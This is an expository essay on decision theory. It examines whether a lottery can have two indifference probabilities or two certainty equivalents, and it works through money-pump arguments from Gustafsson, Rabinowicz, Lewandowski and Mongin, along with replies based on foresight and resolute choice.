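This rule is a version of what decision theorists call maximin, which Lehmann notes many authors have considered rational. Caution seems its natural defence, and could explain why someone prefers a sure trip to a risky ticket. But it can't explain indifference between the two tickets, because the 1% ticket has a 99% chance of the outcome that the person fears. Gustafsson likewise thinks even risk-averse people should accept his dominance principles, because the worse lottery has at least as high a chance of a bad result, which gives a cautious person no reason to favour it.

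When two lotteries have the same worst outcome, Lehmann's own version of maximin prefers the one that makes that outcome less likely. This restores the preference for the 99% ticket, but the person still ignores what the winning prize is. They think a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing is as good as a coin toss between the trip and nothing, although they prefer $1,000 to the trip. The rule Gustafsson calls Stochastic Leximin also compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on up the scale. It satisfies independence, and a person who follows it prefers one candy bar to a gamble with any chance of death.

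Gustafsson argues that people like those Lehmann describes, who prefer A to B but think A0.5C is as good as B0.5C, are open to exploitation. He first makes A slightly worse, say $995 instead of $1,000. By his dominance principle, a coin toss for $995 is worse than a coin toss for $1,000, so it is also worse than a coin toss for B, the trip. But $995 is still better than the trip, and his money pump against violations of independence can exploit that combination of preferences. The argument doesn't work against someone who ranks by the worst outcome alone, because they deny that a coin toss for $995 is worse than one for $1,000. Against them, the case for monotonicity rests on how implausible it is to treat the extra winning numbers as worthless.

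A person can judge the trip itself equal to tickets at two different probabilities if they ignore differences in the middle of the scale. Suppose they regard every chance from 40% to 60% as "about even" and give it a value of 0.5, but treat higher and lower chances normally. If the trip is also worth 0.5, it matches every ticket in that range. This person's preferences are transitive too. But they would pay to raise their chance from 60% to 61% and pay nothing to raise it from 40% to 60%, which is hard to justify.

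### Differences too small to matter

A more reasonable way to deny monotonicity is to say that some differences in probability are too small to matter. Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* gives the example of a die that could conceivably come to rest on one of its twelve edges. Someone is indifferent between betting on six and betting on four. They are also indifferent between betting on six and a bet that wins on six or on any edge, because the chance of an edge is too small to consider. But if they could win a large sum only if the die landed on an edge, they would rather win on any of the twelve edges than on only one of them.

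According to expected utility theory, this person is inconsistent. If adding the edges to the bet on six makes no difference, the edges must have a probability of zero, and then a bet on twelve edges is no better than a bet on one. To allow both opinions, Lehmann gives each edge an infinitesimal probability ε, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. He counts x as definitely larger than y only if (x − y)/x is at least some ordinary positive number.

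The chance of a six is about 1/6, and adding 12ε to it makes an infinitesimal relative difference, so the two bets are equal. For the bets on the edges alone, the relative difference is (12ε − ε)/12ε = 11/12, so twelve edges are definitely better than one. The 60% ticket is also definitely better than the 50% ticket, since the relative difference is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.6 = 1/6. Under Lehmann's proposal, the trip can therefore equal tickets at two different probabilities only if those probabilities are infinitesimally close.

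His axioms for infinitesimal probabilities don't fit the example as well as his definition does. He calls a probability negligible if adding that chance of any lottery to any other lottery makes no difference, and he requires independence for all probabilities that aren't negligible. If the chance of an edge is negligible, a bet on twelve edges and a bet on one are both equal to certain loss, and by transitivity equal to each other. If it isn't negligible, adding the edges to the bet on six must improve it. The axioms therefore rule out the pair of opinions that the example was meant to defend. They do support monotonicity for the two tickets, because the proof mixes lotteries only in proportions such as 0.5 and 0.2, which nobody would call negligible.

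Lehmann also applies the idea to prizes. One lottery gives a chance p of a week in Hawaii and otherwise nothing. Another gives the same chance of Hawaii and otherwise a free copy of the person's favourite magazine. Lehmann thinks a rational person could be indifferent between the two, because people often buy lottery tickets with only the main prize in mind. He sets the utility of Hawaii at 1 and that of the magazine at ε, so that the magazine makes no definite difference to the lottery, although the person would still rather have it than nothing.

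This requires Hawaii to be infinitely better than the magazine. The person would have to give up the magazine for a one-in-a-billion chance of Hawaii, because ε is smaller than any ordinary positive number. Most people who overlook a consolation prize probably wouldn't do that. A simpler explanation is that they aren't thinking about the magazine, and would choose the lottery that includes it if someone reminded them.

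The same problem arises with the die. The chance that a real die lands on an edge may be tiny, but it is presumably an ordinary number, such as one in a million, so someone who ignores differences of that size can't appeal to infinitesimals. If their indifference is transitive, as Lehmann's system requires, they must ignore large differences too. Denti makes this point about money. If someone is indifferent between any two sums that differ by no more than some fixed amount, transitivity makes them indifferent between nothing and a billion dollars. With probabilities, a hundred thousand steps of one in a million lead from the 60% ticket to the 50% ticket, so the person would have to judge the two equally good.

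## Why a lottery can have only one certainty equivalent

A trader can also exploit someone who gives a single lottery two certainty equivalents. Suppose someone says that a 50% chance of $1,000 is exactly as good as $450, and also as good as $400. They have $450, and a trader has the lottery ticket. The trader offers them the ticket for $450, and they agree because they think the two are equally good. The trader then offers to buy the ticket back for $400, and they agree for the same reason. They now have $400 and no ticket, so they have lost $50 regardless of how the lottery turns out.

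Two swaps are enough to make this loss certain, because the person starts and ends with money. The pump with two probabilities needed a third trade, since a 50% ticket can turn out just as well as a 60% ticket. The trader can again add a cent to each offer so that the person considers both swaps an improvement. The trader still makes $49.98.

A change in the person's finances can't explain the two sums, because the rest of their savings stays the same throughout. They are comparing $450, the ticket and $400, each added to those savings.

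### What the proof needs

The contradiction takes three steps:

1. The person thinks $400 is at least as good as the ticket.
2. They think the ticket is at least as good as $450.
3. By transitivity, they think $400 is at least as good as $450.

But they prefer $450 to $400, as nearly everyone does. The same steps work for any two different sums.

The proof doesn't use the ticket's odds, so the same steps work for the weekend trip, a painting or a bet on a horse whose chances nobody knows. It assumes only transitivity and a strict preference for more money. It doesn't need independence, continuity or even the monotonicity that the proof for indifference probabilities used.

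The result therefore covers many people whom expected utility theory doesn't describe. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2025) lists a wide range of transitive preferences over gambles, including several that violate independence and some that leave some gambles unranked. None of these allows two certainty equivalents for one lottery, as long as the person prefers more money to less. For example, the person in the last section who squares probabilities gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.25. If they value money in proportion to its amount, they judge the ticket equal to $250 and no other sum.

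The preference for more money matters. Someone who needs $400 to pay a debt tonight and has no use for more may think $400, $450 and the ticket are all equally good. They would accept both swaps and lose $50, but they wouldn't care about the loss.

Under expected utility theory there is also a formula. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, write the certainty equivalent of a lottery X as

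CE(X) = u⁻¹(E[u(X)]).

A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sum of money whose utility equals the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If utility always rises with money, no two sums have the same utility, so a lottery can't have two certainty equivalents.

Economists often work with the risk premium instead, which is the average payout minus the certainty equivalent. It is central to the theory in Pratt's (1964) *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*. The ticket pays $500 on average, so someone who finds it exactly as good as $400 has a risk premium of $100. If the ticket were also exactly as good as $450, the same person would also have a risk premium of $50.

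### One sum for many lotteries

Suppose a person has $1,000 in savings, and the utility of their total wealth is its logarithm, so doubling their wealth adds the same utility however rich they are. The 50% ticket leaves them with either $2,000 or $1,000. The average of the logarithms of these two amounts is the logarithm of √(2,000 × 1,000), which is the logarithm of about 1,414.21. Having the ticket is therefore as good as having about $1,414.21 in total, so its certainty equivalent is about $414.21.

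Each lottery has at most one certainty equivalent, but any number of lotteries can share the same one. A 25% chance of $3,000 is also as good as $414.21 to this person, although its average payout is $750 and the 50% ticket's is only $500. By transitivity, the two lotteries are equally good to this person.

If the prize stays at $1,000, this person's certainty equivalent for a chance p of winning is

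1,000 × (2ᵖ − 1).

The certainty equivalent is about $320 for a 40% chance, $414 for 50% and $516 for 60%. Solving the formula for the probability instead gives the indifference probability of a sure amount. A sure $400 is exactly as good as a 48.5% chance, and a sure $450 as a 53.6% chance.

This formula can be drawn as a curve, with the chance of winning on the horizontal axis and the matching sum on the vertical axis. If the curve were vertical at 50%, the 50% ticket would have several certainty equivalents, which transitivity and the preference for more money rule out. If the curve were flat from 50% to 60%, one sum would have several indifference probabilities, which monotonicity rules out.

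A person can break one of these rules without breaking the other. Suppose someone thinks the trip is exactly as good as a 50% ticket, a 60% ticket and $400 in cash. Each ticket can still have a single certainty equivalent, $400. The person's mistake shows only when they compare the two tickets.

Keffert and Schweizer treat a person who looks only at the worst outcome as the limit of increasing risk aversion, and take the worst prize as that person's certainty equivalent. The curve is then flat at $0 for every probability below 100%, but each ticket still has only one certainty equivalent.

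### When no sum matches the lottery

A lottery can also fail to have a certainty equivalent, possibly because the person can't rank it against some sums of money. Maccheroni and colleagues draw on the work of the economist Harry Markowitz to define preferences. Under their definition, one gamble is at least as good as another only if its average payout is at least as high and its variance (how spread out the payouts are) is no higher.

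Two gambles are then equally good only if they have the same average and the same variance. A sure sum has zero variance and the 50% ticket doesn't, so no sure sum can be as good as the ticket without being better. A sum of $500 or more is better. Any smaller sum is neither better than the ticket, nor worse, nor equal to it. Even receiving nothing doesn't count as worse than the ticket, although the ticket can never pay less than that, so the definition is hard to accept as a complete account of rational preference.

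A certainty equivalent may be missing even if the person can rank everything. Suppose someone always prefers the higher average payout, and prefers the safer option if the averages are the same. They prefer $500 to the ticket because $500 is safer. But they prefer the ticket to any smaller sum, even $499.99, because its average is higher. So no sum is exactly as good as the ticket. These preferences violate continuity, as do those of the person who wouldn't risk death for a second candy bar.

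But a lottery can have a certainty equivalent even when a person's preferences violate the continuity axiom. Keffert and Schweizer point out that someone who judges lotteries only by their worst outcome violates the axiom, yet this person has a certainty equivalent for every lottery with finitely many money prizes.

Unlimited prizes can also leave a lottery with no certainty equivalent. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $1 if this happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. The average payout is infinite, so someone who ranks gambles by their average payout prefers the game to any sum of money. But a person with logarithmic utility and $50,000 in savings would be indifferent between the game and about $9.

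If a lottery has finitely many money prizes and utility increases continuously with money, the lottery has a certainty equivalent between its worst and best prizes. This amount may not be a whole number of cents. For the 50% ticket above, it is exactly 1,000 × (√2 − 1), which is irrational.

### Buying and selling prices

People can name two prices for the same lottery, which look like two certainty equivalents, without being inconsistent. If the person with $1,000 in savings and logarithmic utility also owns the 50% ticket, they will sell it for no less than $414.21. If they have the $1,000 but no ticket, they will pay at most $381.97 for one.

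Lewandowski (2014), in *Buying and selling price for risky lotteries and expected utility theory*, defines the two prices with separate equations, following Howard Raiffa's 1968 lectures on decision analysis. Let W be the person's wealth without the lottery and X the lottery's payout. The selling price S and the buying price B satisfy

E[u(W + X)] = u(W + S)

E[u(W + X − B)] = u(W).

An owner compares keeping the lottery with having S instead. A buyer compares having the lottery and B less money with staying as they are. For the person in the example, the equation for B becomes

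(2,000 − B) × (1,000 − B) = 1,000².

Its solution below $1,000 is about $381.97.

The two prices come from different comparisons of total wealth. At the selling price, an equal chance of $2,000 or $1,000 is exactly as good as $1,414.21. At the buying price, an equal chance of $1,618.03 or $618.03 is exactly as good as $1,000. Only the selling price is a certainty equivalent, because it is the sum that is exactly as good as the lottery when either is added to the same savings. *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024), an online summary of Pratt's paper, also distinguishes the cash equivalent from the bid price.

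If the person buys the ticket for $381.97, they have $618.03 and the ticket, and their selling price falls from $414.21 to $381.97, the amount they just paid. Lewandowski (2013), in *Risk Attitudes, Buying and Selling Price for a Lottery and Simple Strategies*, proves that for any lottery, the selling price after such a purchase equals the price paid, and that someone who sells at their selling price would buy the lottery back at that same price.

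| What the person has | Price that leaves them indifferent |
|---|---|
| $1,000 and the ticket | sell for $414.21 |
| $1,000 and no ticket | buy for $381.97 |
| $618.03 and the ticket | sell for $381.97 |
| $1,414.21 and no ticket | buy for $414.21 |

To profit, a trader must sell the person the ticket for more than it costs to buy it back. A person who starts with $1,000 and no ticket will pay at most $381.97 for it. After paying that much, the person will want $381.97 to return it, so the trader only breaks even. If the trader charges less, the person is richer after the purchase and will want more than $381.97 to return the ticket, so the trader loses money. Lewandowski uses this reasoning to show that the gap between the person's buying and selling prices allows no money pump, whether the person starts with or without the ticket.

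The gap exists because the person becomes less cautious about a given risk as they get richer. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, describe Pratt's measure of this caution, −u″(w)/u′(w), and his result that if the measure falls as wealth rises, the risk premium for a given lottery also falls. For logarithmic utility the measure is 1/w. The owner with $1,000 in savings has a risk premium of about $86 for the ticket, while the buyer, who has $618.03 left after paying $381.97 for it, has a risk premium of about $118.

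If the measure is the same at every level of wealth, the buying and selling prices are equal. Someone whose measure is always 0.001 would buy or sell the ticket for about $380, whether they had $1,000 or $1 million. The gap also shrinks when the lottery is small compared with the person's wealth. With logarithmic utility and $100,000 in savings, both prices are about $498.75 and differ by less than a cent.

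So wealth poorly explains the much larger gaps that experimenters report for small lotteries, unless people ignore most of what they own. Lewandowski suggests that people consider only a small budget set aside for gambling. For a 50% chance of €100, a budget of about €44 and logarithmic utility give a selling price 30% higher than the buying price. He concedes that he has no theory of how people set the budget, which makes the idea hard to test fully.

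### Two lotteries in opposite orders

A person can even rank two lotteries one way by selling price and the opposite way by buying price. In an example of Lewandowski's, one ticket gives a 50% chance of $100 and another gives a 75% chance of $40. The person has $60 and a utility of −1/w, where w is their wealth, which makes them more risk averse than someone with logarithmic utility. They would sell the $100 ticket for at least $27.27 and the $40 ticket for at least $25.71. But they would pay at most $21.69 for the $100 ticket and at most $23.54 for the $40 ticket.

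This is consistent too. Paying for a ticket leaves the person with less money if it loses, and the $100 ticket loses more often. If the person had less than $50 or more than $75, they would rank the tickets in the same order for buying and selling.

The person would be inconsistent if they preferred the $40 ticket in a straight choice but gave the $100 ticket the higher certainty equivalent. Economists call this pattern preference reversal. Say the certainty equivalents are $27 for the $100 ticket and $25 for the $40 ticket. Lewandowski describes a pump that works as follows, with sums filled in:

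1. The person owns the $100 ticket and pays 50 cents to swap it for the $40 ticket, which they prefer.
2. They swap the $40 ticket for $25.
3. They pay $27 to get the $100 ticket back.

If losing a few dollars doesn't change the person's preferences, they end up with the ticket they started with and $2.50 less. Each lottery here has only one certainty equivalent, so the uniqueness claim holds, but the person's preferences are not transitive.

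The pump works only if the $27 is a true certainty equivalent. Someone who would sell the $100 ticket for $27 but wouldn't pay $27 for it will refuse the last trade. Lewandowski considers people like this, who judge each trade by the gain or loss it brings and give losses extra weight.

Suppose a person gives losses twice the weight of gains and owns the ticket with a 50% chance of winning $1,000. If they sell it for S, they gain S if the ticket would have lost and lose 1,000 − S if it would have won. These balance when S = 2 × (1,000 − S), so their selling price is about $667. If they buy the ticket for B, they either gain 1,000 − B or lose B, so their buying price is about $333. If someone offers them either the ticket or a sum of money as a gift, they compare two gains and are indifferent when the sum is $500.

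This person gives three sums for one ticket because they count gains and losses from a different starting point each time. Differences in wealth don't explain the three sums. From any one starting point, only one sum is worth the same to them as the ticket. A trader can't make money from the person's buying and selling prices, since the trader would have to buy the ticket from them for $667 and sell it back for $333. Still, the person would need to explain why owning a ticket should double what it is worth to them.

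### A dealer's two prices

Dealers in financial markets also quote two prices. The accounting firm PwC describes them as standing ready to buy at the bid price and sell at the ask price. A dealer in lottery tickets might bid $400 for the 50% ticket and ask $450 for it.

The dealer is willing to trade at either quote and hopes to gain both ways. If their certainty equivalent for the ticket is $425, they gain $25 by their own valuation whether they buy or sell. They don't think the ticket is exactly as good as $400, or they would have no reason to prefer buying it at that price to doing nothing.

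The difference between the quotes can be a fee for trading immediately. Treasury & Risk's *Sometimes It Costs Money to Sell a Lot of Bonds* (2016) gives the example of a widget with a fair price of $100. An owner who needs to sell it immediately might get $99.90 from an intermediary, who keeps ten cents for the service, even if both agree that the widget is worth $100.

A person whose certainty equivalents for a ticket are both $400 and $450 accepts paying $450 for it and selling it for $400. A dealer who bid $450 and asked $400 would likewise lose $50 to anyone who sold them a ticket and bought it back.

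## Whether a person with foresight would still be exploited

The three trades that cost the person $20 work on someone who considers each offer separately. *Risk*, a chapter of lecture notes on decision theory, calls this myopic, because the person treats each decision as the only one they will ever face. Someone who knows the trader's whole plan can see that they would end up with their original ticket and $20 less, and can refuse one of the trades.

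As Rabinowicz points out in *Money Pump with Foresight*, a money-pump argument has to work even on a victim who knows the exploiter's plan.

### Looking ahead

Backward induction means working out what one would choose at the last offer, using that prediction to choose at the offer before it, and so on back to the first. Take the version of the trades in which the trader adds a cent to each of the first two swaps:

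1. At the third offer, the person would have the 50% ticket and two cents. They would pay the $20 for the 60% ticket.
2. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to the 60% ticket and a loss of $19.98. Refusing it leaves them with the trip and a cent. They think the trip is as good as the 60% ticket with no loss at all, so they would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to the trip and a cent, which they prefer to the 60% ticket. They accept.

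The person stops after one trade and is a cent better off. Without the cents, they would have no reason to make even that trade. Rabinowicz quotes the philosopher Frederic Schick, who wrote that someone in this position "need not act as if he wore blinders".

Rabinowicz defended this way out himself in 1995, but two years later he found a pump that gets around it. The trader still makes only three offers, but now repeats any offer that the person refuses. The result depends only on how many trades the person makes:

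| Trades made | What the person ends up with |
|---|---|
| None | the 60% ticket |
| One | the trip and one cent |
| Two | the 50% ticket and two cents |
| Three | the 60% ticket, minus $19.98 |

The person prefers each row to the one above it, so they will accept the last offer, whichever trade it is. At the second offer, they know this, so they know that refusing would mean making one trade fewer in total, which they like less. They therefore accept the second offer, and they accept the first for the same reason. They lose $19.98 despite foreseeing the loss.

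This reasoning depends on people continuing to trust their own judgement after a mistake. It implies that refusing the first offer is a mistake, and someone who had made it might expect to make another, such as refusing the second offer too. They would then trade only once and end up with the trip and a cent, which is much better than the 60% ticket minus $19.98. A person who predicts this has a good reason to refuse the first offer. Rabinowicz thinks that in a short series people can dismiss an earlier slip as an isolated error, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that rationality requires them to do so.

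### Paying the trader to leave

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz answered this worry in 2020 with the Upfront Money Pump. The trader first offers to go away for a small fee. If the person refuses, the trader offers a swap, and if they refuse that, a different swap. Accepting any of the three offers ends the dealings.

This pump works on people with a cycle of strict preferences, but it fails against the person with the trip. If P is the 60% ticket, Q is the 50% ticket and B is the trip, the person prefers P to Q and judges B equal to both. When they own P, the trader first offers to leave for $20, then offers Q for P, and finally offers B for P.

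At the third offer the person is indifferent, so they might keep P or take B. At the second offer they compare Q with a future in which they have either P or B. P is better than Q and B is no worse, so they refuse. At the first offer they compare paying $20 to keep P with getting P or B for nothing, and they refuse again, so the trader earns nothing.

Here the person has to choose without knowing exactly what they would do later. Gustafsson's rule for such cases is to reject an option if every result of the alternative is at least as good as every result of the option, and some result of the alternative is better than some result of the option. Only results the person could reach by rational choices count.

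*Risk* states that almost every violation of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms can lead to an avoidable loss, but it works through only the case of a strict cycle. The argument needs something more when there is a single strict preference and two ties, and Gustafsson offers two ways to complete it.

### Adding costs to break the ties

The first repair uses the cycle that Gustafsson derives by attaching small costs to the options, here the earlier $5 fee on the trip and $20 fee on the 60% ticket. In symbols, with a minus sign for an option with its fee,

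Q ≻ B⁻ ≻ P⁻ ≻ Q.

The symbol ≻ means "is strictly preferred to". All three preferences are now strict, so the trader can use the Upfront Money Pump. Suppose the person owns the 50% ticket. The trader offers to leave for $1. This is small enough that, even after paying it, the person would prefer the 50% ticket to the trip with its fee.

| Offer | If the person accepts | If they refuse | What they choose |
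|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | the 60% ticket, $20 poorer | the 50% ticket | accept |
| 2 | the trip, $5 poorer | the 60% ticket, $20 poorer | accept |
| 1 | the 50% ticket, $1 poorer | the trip, $5 poorer | accept |

The table starts with the last offer because the person works backward. They pay the dollar at the first offer, and the trader never has to make the other two. They could have kept the same ticket for free by refusing all three.

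This result doesn't require people to trust themselves to choose rationally after a mistake. Suppose the person could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. They would still be rational there, so they would accept. But then refusing the second offer was irrational, since it led to something worse than the trip with its fee. So nobody can reach the third offer without an irrational choice. Now suppose the person could reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally. The irrational choice must then be refusing the second offer, so they would accept it. But then refusing the first offer was irrational, because it led to something worse than paying the dollar, so the only rational choice is to pay.

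The trader can raise the price by adding earlier offers, as long as the person's preferences stay the same when the same small sum is subtracted from every option. The person prefers the 60% ticket minus $21 to the 50% ticket minus $1, the trip minus $6 to the 60% ticket minus $21, and the 50% ticket minus $2 to the trip minus $6. Adding offers of these three preferred options at the start, in reverse order, therefore raises the payment from $1 to $2. With 300 offers in all, the person would pay $100 at the first one.

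One objection is that the person did nothing wrong by paying, because they couldn't count on themselves to refuse the later offers, so keeping the ticket for free wasn't really an option. Gustafsson agrees that the payment seems rational given their preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why the person can't count on refusing.

Thoma raised a related objection in 2020, arguing that the two parts of the argument need different aims. Predicting one's later choices makes sense if one aims at each moment to get the best option still open, while criticising the final loss makes sense if one aims to do well among the options open at the start. Gustafsson sees no reason why a rational person couldn't have both aims, since they never conflict for people who follow expected utility theory. Someone who accepts only the first aim can still reply that paying the dollar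 was the best they could do.

### Whether a small cost must break a tie

The more serious doubt is about the cycle itself. The cycle depends on the part of transitivity that Gustafsson admits assuming, which is that if two options are equally good, adding a cost to one makes it worse than the other. The person with the trip has a particular reason to deny this.

The 60% ticket with a $20 fee is worse than the plain 60% ticket and better than the plain 50% ticket. Since the person thinks the trip is equal to both plain tickets, it would be natural for them to think it equal to the ticket with the fee as well. Gustafsson's principle instead requires the trip to be better than the ticket with the fee, even though the trip is only equal to the 50% ticket, which is worse than the ticket with the fee.

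Gustafsson discusses a similar case. Someone might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and stay indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1, even though they would rather go to Boston for free than pay the dollar. He replies that people whose indifference survives a small cost are open to another pump, which he designed for people who can't rank their options. He doesn't use his principle to dismiss the case, and he also gives an argument that doesn't rely on it.

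### Rotating the prizes

The second repair turns the three options into prizes in three gambles. A roll of a die decides which prize the person gets:

| Gamble | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% ticket | 50% ticket | trip |
| Second | 50% ticket | trip | 60% ticket |
| Third | trip | 60% ticket | 50% ticket |

If the die shows 1 or 2, the first gamble gives the 60% ticket and the second gives only the 50% ticket. On any other roll, the person thinks the two gambles' prizes are equally good. The person should therefore prefer the first gamble, since it is never worse and sometimes better. In the same way, the second gamble is better than the third on a 5 or 6 and equally good otherwise, and the third is better than the first on a 3 or 4 and equally good otherwise.

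The person now strictly prefers the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. If they own the first, a trader can ask for a small fee to leave. If they refuse to pay, the trader will offer to swap for the second gamble and then for the third, all before the roll. The person foresees that if they turned down the second, they would later accept the third. They prefer the second to the third, so they would accept the second. To avoid ending up with it, they pay the fee and keep the first.

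Gustafsson published this construction in *A Money-Pump for Acyclic Intransitive Preferences* (2010). It relies on a dominance principle, which requires people to prefer one gamble to another if the first gives a result at least as good in every event and better in at least one event that might happen. The usual counterexamples to transitivity, such as the trips to Austin and Boston, are not counterexamples to dominance, so a person can accept dominance without already accepting that ties are transitive.

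With a fair die, though, all three gambles give a one-in-three chance of each prize. Someone who cares only about the prizes and their probabilities should treat them as the same lottery, yet dominance requires a strict preference between any two of them. A defender of the two equivalences could say that this makes dominance doubtful for people with intransitive preferences, while a critic could say that it reveals the inconsistency before any trader appears. The trader can avoid the coincidence by giving the three columns unequal chances, such as by assigning them to rolls of 1 to 3, 4 or 5, and 6, and dominance still gives the same three preferences.

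Schumm's earlier attempt, in 1987, used different qualities of an object instead of different rolls of a die. Rabinowicz describes three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer can't tell similar shades apart but has preferences between more distinct ones. The red balls make the first box better than the third, the blue balls make the second better than the first, and the green balls make the third better than the second. Each colour settles one comparison and leaves the other two tied, so the buyer's strict preferences over the boxes form a cycle. But this requires the same pattern of two ties and one preference for each of three qualities. The person with the trip has shown this pattern only once, and the die lets the trader reuse it.

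### Mongin's doubts about the die

Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, accepts the dominance principle but questions whether the trader can always apply it. He first objects that a trader can't dictate what people believe. The person might think one of the events is impossible, whatever the trader says about the die.

Suppose the person is sure that the die won't show 1 or 2. They still prefer the second gamble to the third and the third to the first, but they lose their reason to prefer the first to the second. Mongin calls the result a well-behaved ordering. But the first and second gambles now have equally good prizes in every event the person considers possible, so the person should be indifferent between them, which makes their preferences intransitive again.

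Gustafsson's book has a pump for preferences of this form, with two strict preferences and one tie. The person starts with the second gamble, and the trader makes up to four offers:

1. Keep the second gamble for a small fee.
2. Swap it for the third gamble.
3. Swap it for the first gamble plus a small bonus.
4. Swap it for the first gamble alone.

The person is indifferent at the fourth offer. They would accept the third, because the first gamble with a bonus is better than the first gamble alone and no worse than the second. They would accept the second offer because they prefer the third gamble to the first, even when the first comes with the bonus. They therefore pay the fee. This pump assumes that the person can rank all the options, and that adding a small bonus to one of two equal options doesn't make it worse than the other, though it need not make it better.

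If the person thinks two of the events are impossible, the gambles still leave them with one strict preference and two ties. But they already accept the stated odds on the two tickets, so it would be strange for them to distrust the die.

Mongin's deeper objection is that preferences may depend on the event. He imagines a rock climber choosing between Mont Blanc (4,810 metres), Monte Rosa (4,633) and Gran Paradiso (4,061) for a climb a year from now. The climber will find all three equally dull if he is in excellent shape by then, and equally horrendous if he is in poor shape. He will prefer Mont Blanc to Gran Paradiso only if he is in fair shape, and even then he can't tell either of them from Monte Rosa. If his fitness determines which climb each gamble gives him, only one of the three columns, the one for fair shape, contains a strict preference, and no cycle appears.

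One answer is to decide the prizes with a roulette wheel instead. Mongin replies that the climber is still uncertain about his fitness whatever colour comes up, so each colour covers several situations in which his preferences differ. This reply seems inadequate, because if the wheel has nothing to do with his fitness, learning the colour gives him no reason to change his overall preferences, and the same two ties and one preference should hold for every colour. The same applies to the trip. The person may value it more if the weekend is sunny, so the trader should decide the prizes with a die rather than the weather.

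Mongin objects only that the argument is "restricted in scope", not that it is invalid. It does not apply to someone whose preferences change with the roll of any die. Such a person is hard to imagine, and judging the trip equal to two tickets doesn't give anyone such preferences.

### Sticking to a plan

Both repairs assume that only the options still open matter to a choice, so what the person turned down or planned earlier makes no difference when they consider the third offer. The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected this assumption. He recommended choosing a plan at the start and then carrying it out, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person who owns the 50% ticket could plan to refuse all three offers in the $1 pump, and would keep the ticket without paying anything.

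The plan becomes difficult to follow at the third offer, when the person has the 50% ticket and can exchange it for the 60% ticket with a $20 fee, which they prefer. To stick to the plan, they would have to choose the option they like less. Gustafsson argues that this is irrational, because their preferences already take into account everything they care about. One could reply that following the plan is still better than never having made it. Gustafsson answers that the person can no longer choose never to have made it, and that the alternative is now the 60% ticket with its fee.

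McClennen thought that adopting a plan can change what a person prefers. Someone who resolves to keep the 50% ticket might then no longer want the other one. Gustafsson replies that if people must give up their preferences to avoid exploitation, "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments".

They could also bind themselves, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But the trader's three offers don't include this option, and if it were available, it might cost more than the dollar.

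The person might also care about the plan itself, or about not being a victim. Gustafsson considers this a mistake like caring about money already spent. At the third offer, any reasons they had for the plan no longer apply, and a past decision is not a reason on its own. His reply is less convincing at the first offer, where the person has lost nothing yet and might refuse because they hate paying for their own ticket. He answers that they can already predict they won't keep the ticket for free, so they should treat that chance as lost too.

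It can seem reasonable to care about options that are no longer open. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one treat and two children, a daughter and a son. She would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. Once the coin lands heads, she wants to give the treat to her daughter rather than toss again, although she didn't favor her daughter before the toss. *Risk*, which tells a version of the story, considers it absurd to claim that rational people can't value fairness. Gustafsson agrees that the mother's preference may be rational, but says that getting a treat fairly and getting it unfairly are different outcomes. On this view, her choice after the toss depends only on outcomes still open to her. He sees no comparable difference between a 50% ticket that someone planned to keep and one that they didn't plan to keep.

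Under a milder rule, the person follows their plan unless they prefer to depart from it. This protects them from the two plain swaps, because they can plan to keep the 60% ticket and don't prefer the trip to it. It doesn't protect them from the $1 pump, where they strictly prefer to accept each offer once they take their later choices into account.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed a different restriction, self-regulation, which requires people to avoid, if they can, any choice that may lead to a result they wouldn't have picked from all those available at the start. Nobody would pick the 50% ticket minus a dollar when they could have the same ticket for free, so the person refuses the first offer. Gustafsson objects that this doesn't answer the proof that refusing is irrational. He also builds a pump against which self-regulation gives no protection.

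With the options used here, a fair die gives the person the 50% ticket, the trip with its $5 fee or the 60% ticket with its $20 fee. After the roll, the trader will offer to exchange whichever they get for the one they prefer to it, for two cents. The person knows they will accept, which will leave them with the same one-in-three chance of each prize but two cents poorer. Before the roll, the trader offers to leave for one cent. Whether the person pays or refuses, they end up with something they wouldn't have picked at the start, so self-regulation rules out neither choice. They pay the one cent to avoid losing two.

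Rabinowicz takes a middle position on resolute choice. He thinks people can sometimes control their later decisions and that this ability is useful, but that rationality doesn't require it. He compares a person over time with a married couple who share their savings. A trader can exploit the couple if husband and wife rank the options differently, even if both are rational.

For this reason, Rabinowicz doubts that exploitability alone proves anyone irrational. He gives the example of someone who expects brainwashing to make them unduly sceptical of some claim. In a simplified version, they now give the claim a 75% chance of being true and pay $15 for a bet that returns $20 if it is. After the brainwashing they think the chance is 50%, and they sell the bet back for $10. They lose $5 whether or not the claim is true, yet it was reasonable to distrust their future opinion. Rabinowicz admits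 that the comparison is imperfect, because people with cyclic preferences don't expect their judgement to get worse. The person with the trip likewise expects to have the same preferences at every offer, so it is harder to blame the dollar they lose on a change in their judgement.

### Whether it matters that such offers are rare

Few people will ever meet a trader who makes these offers. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has objected that someone who thinks such offers are unlikely may not need to worry about them. Others have pointed out that the losses could be tiny, or that competition between exploiters would drive down the prices they charge.

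Gustafsson replies that the argument is about the preferences, not the expected loss. He assumes that if a set of preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, it is irrational to have those preferences in every situation. Otherwise a person's rationality would depend on luck, such as whether a trader comes by. For the same reason, any avoidable payment is enough for the argument, even a cent.

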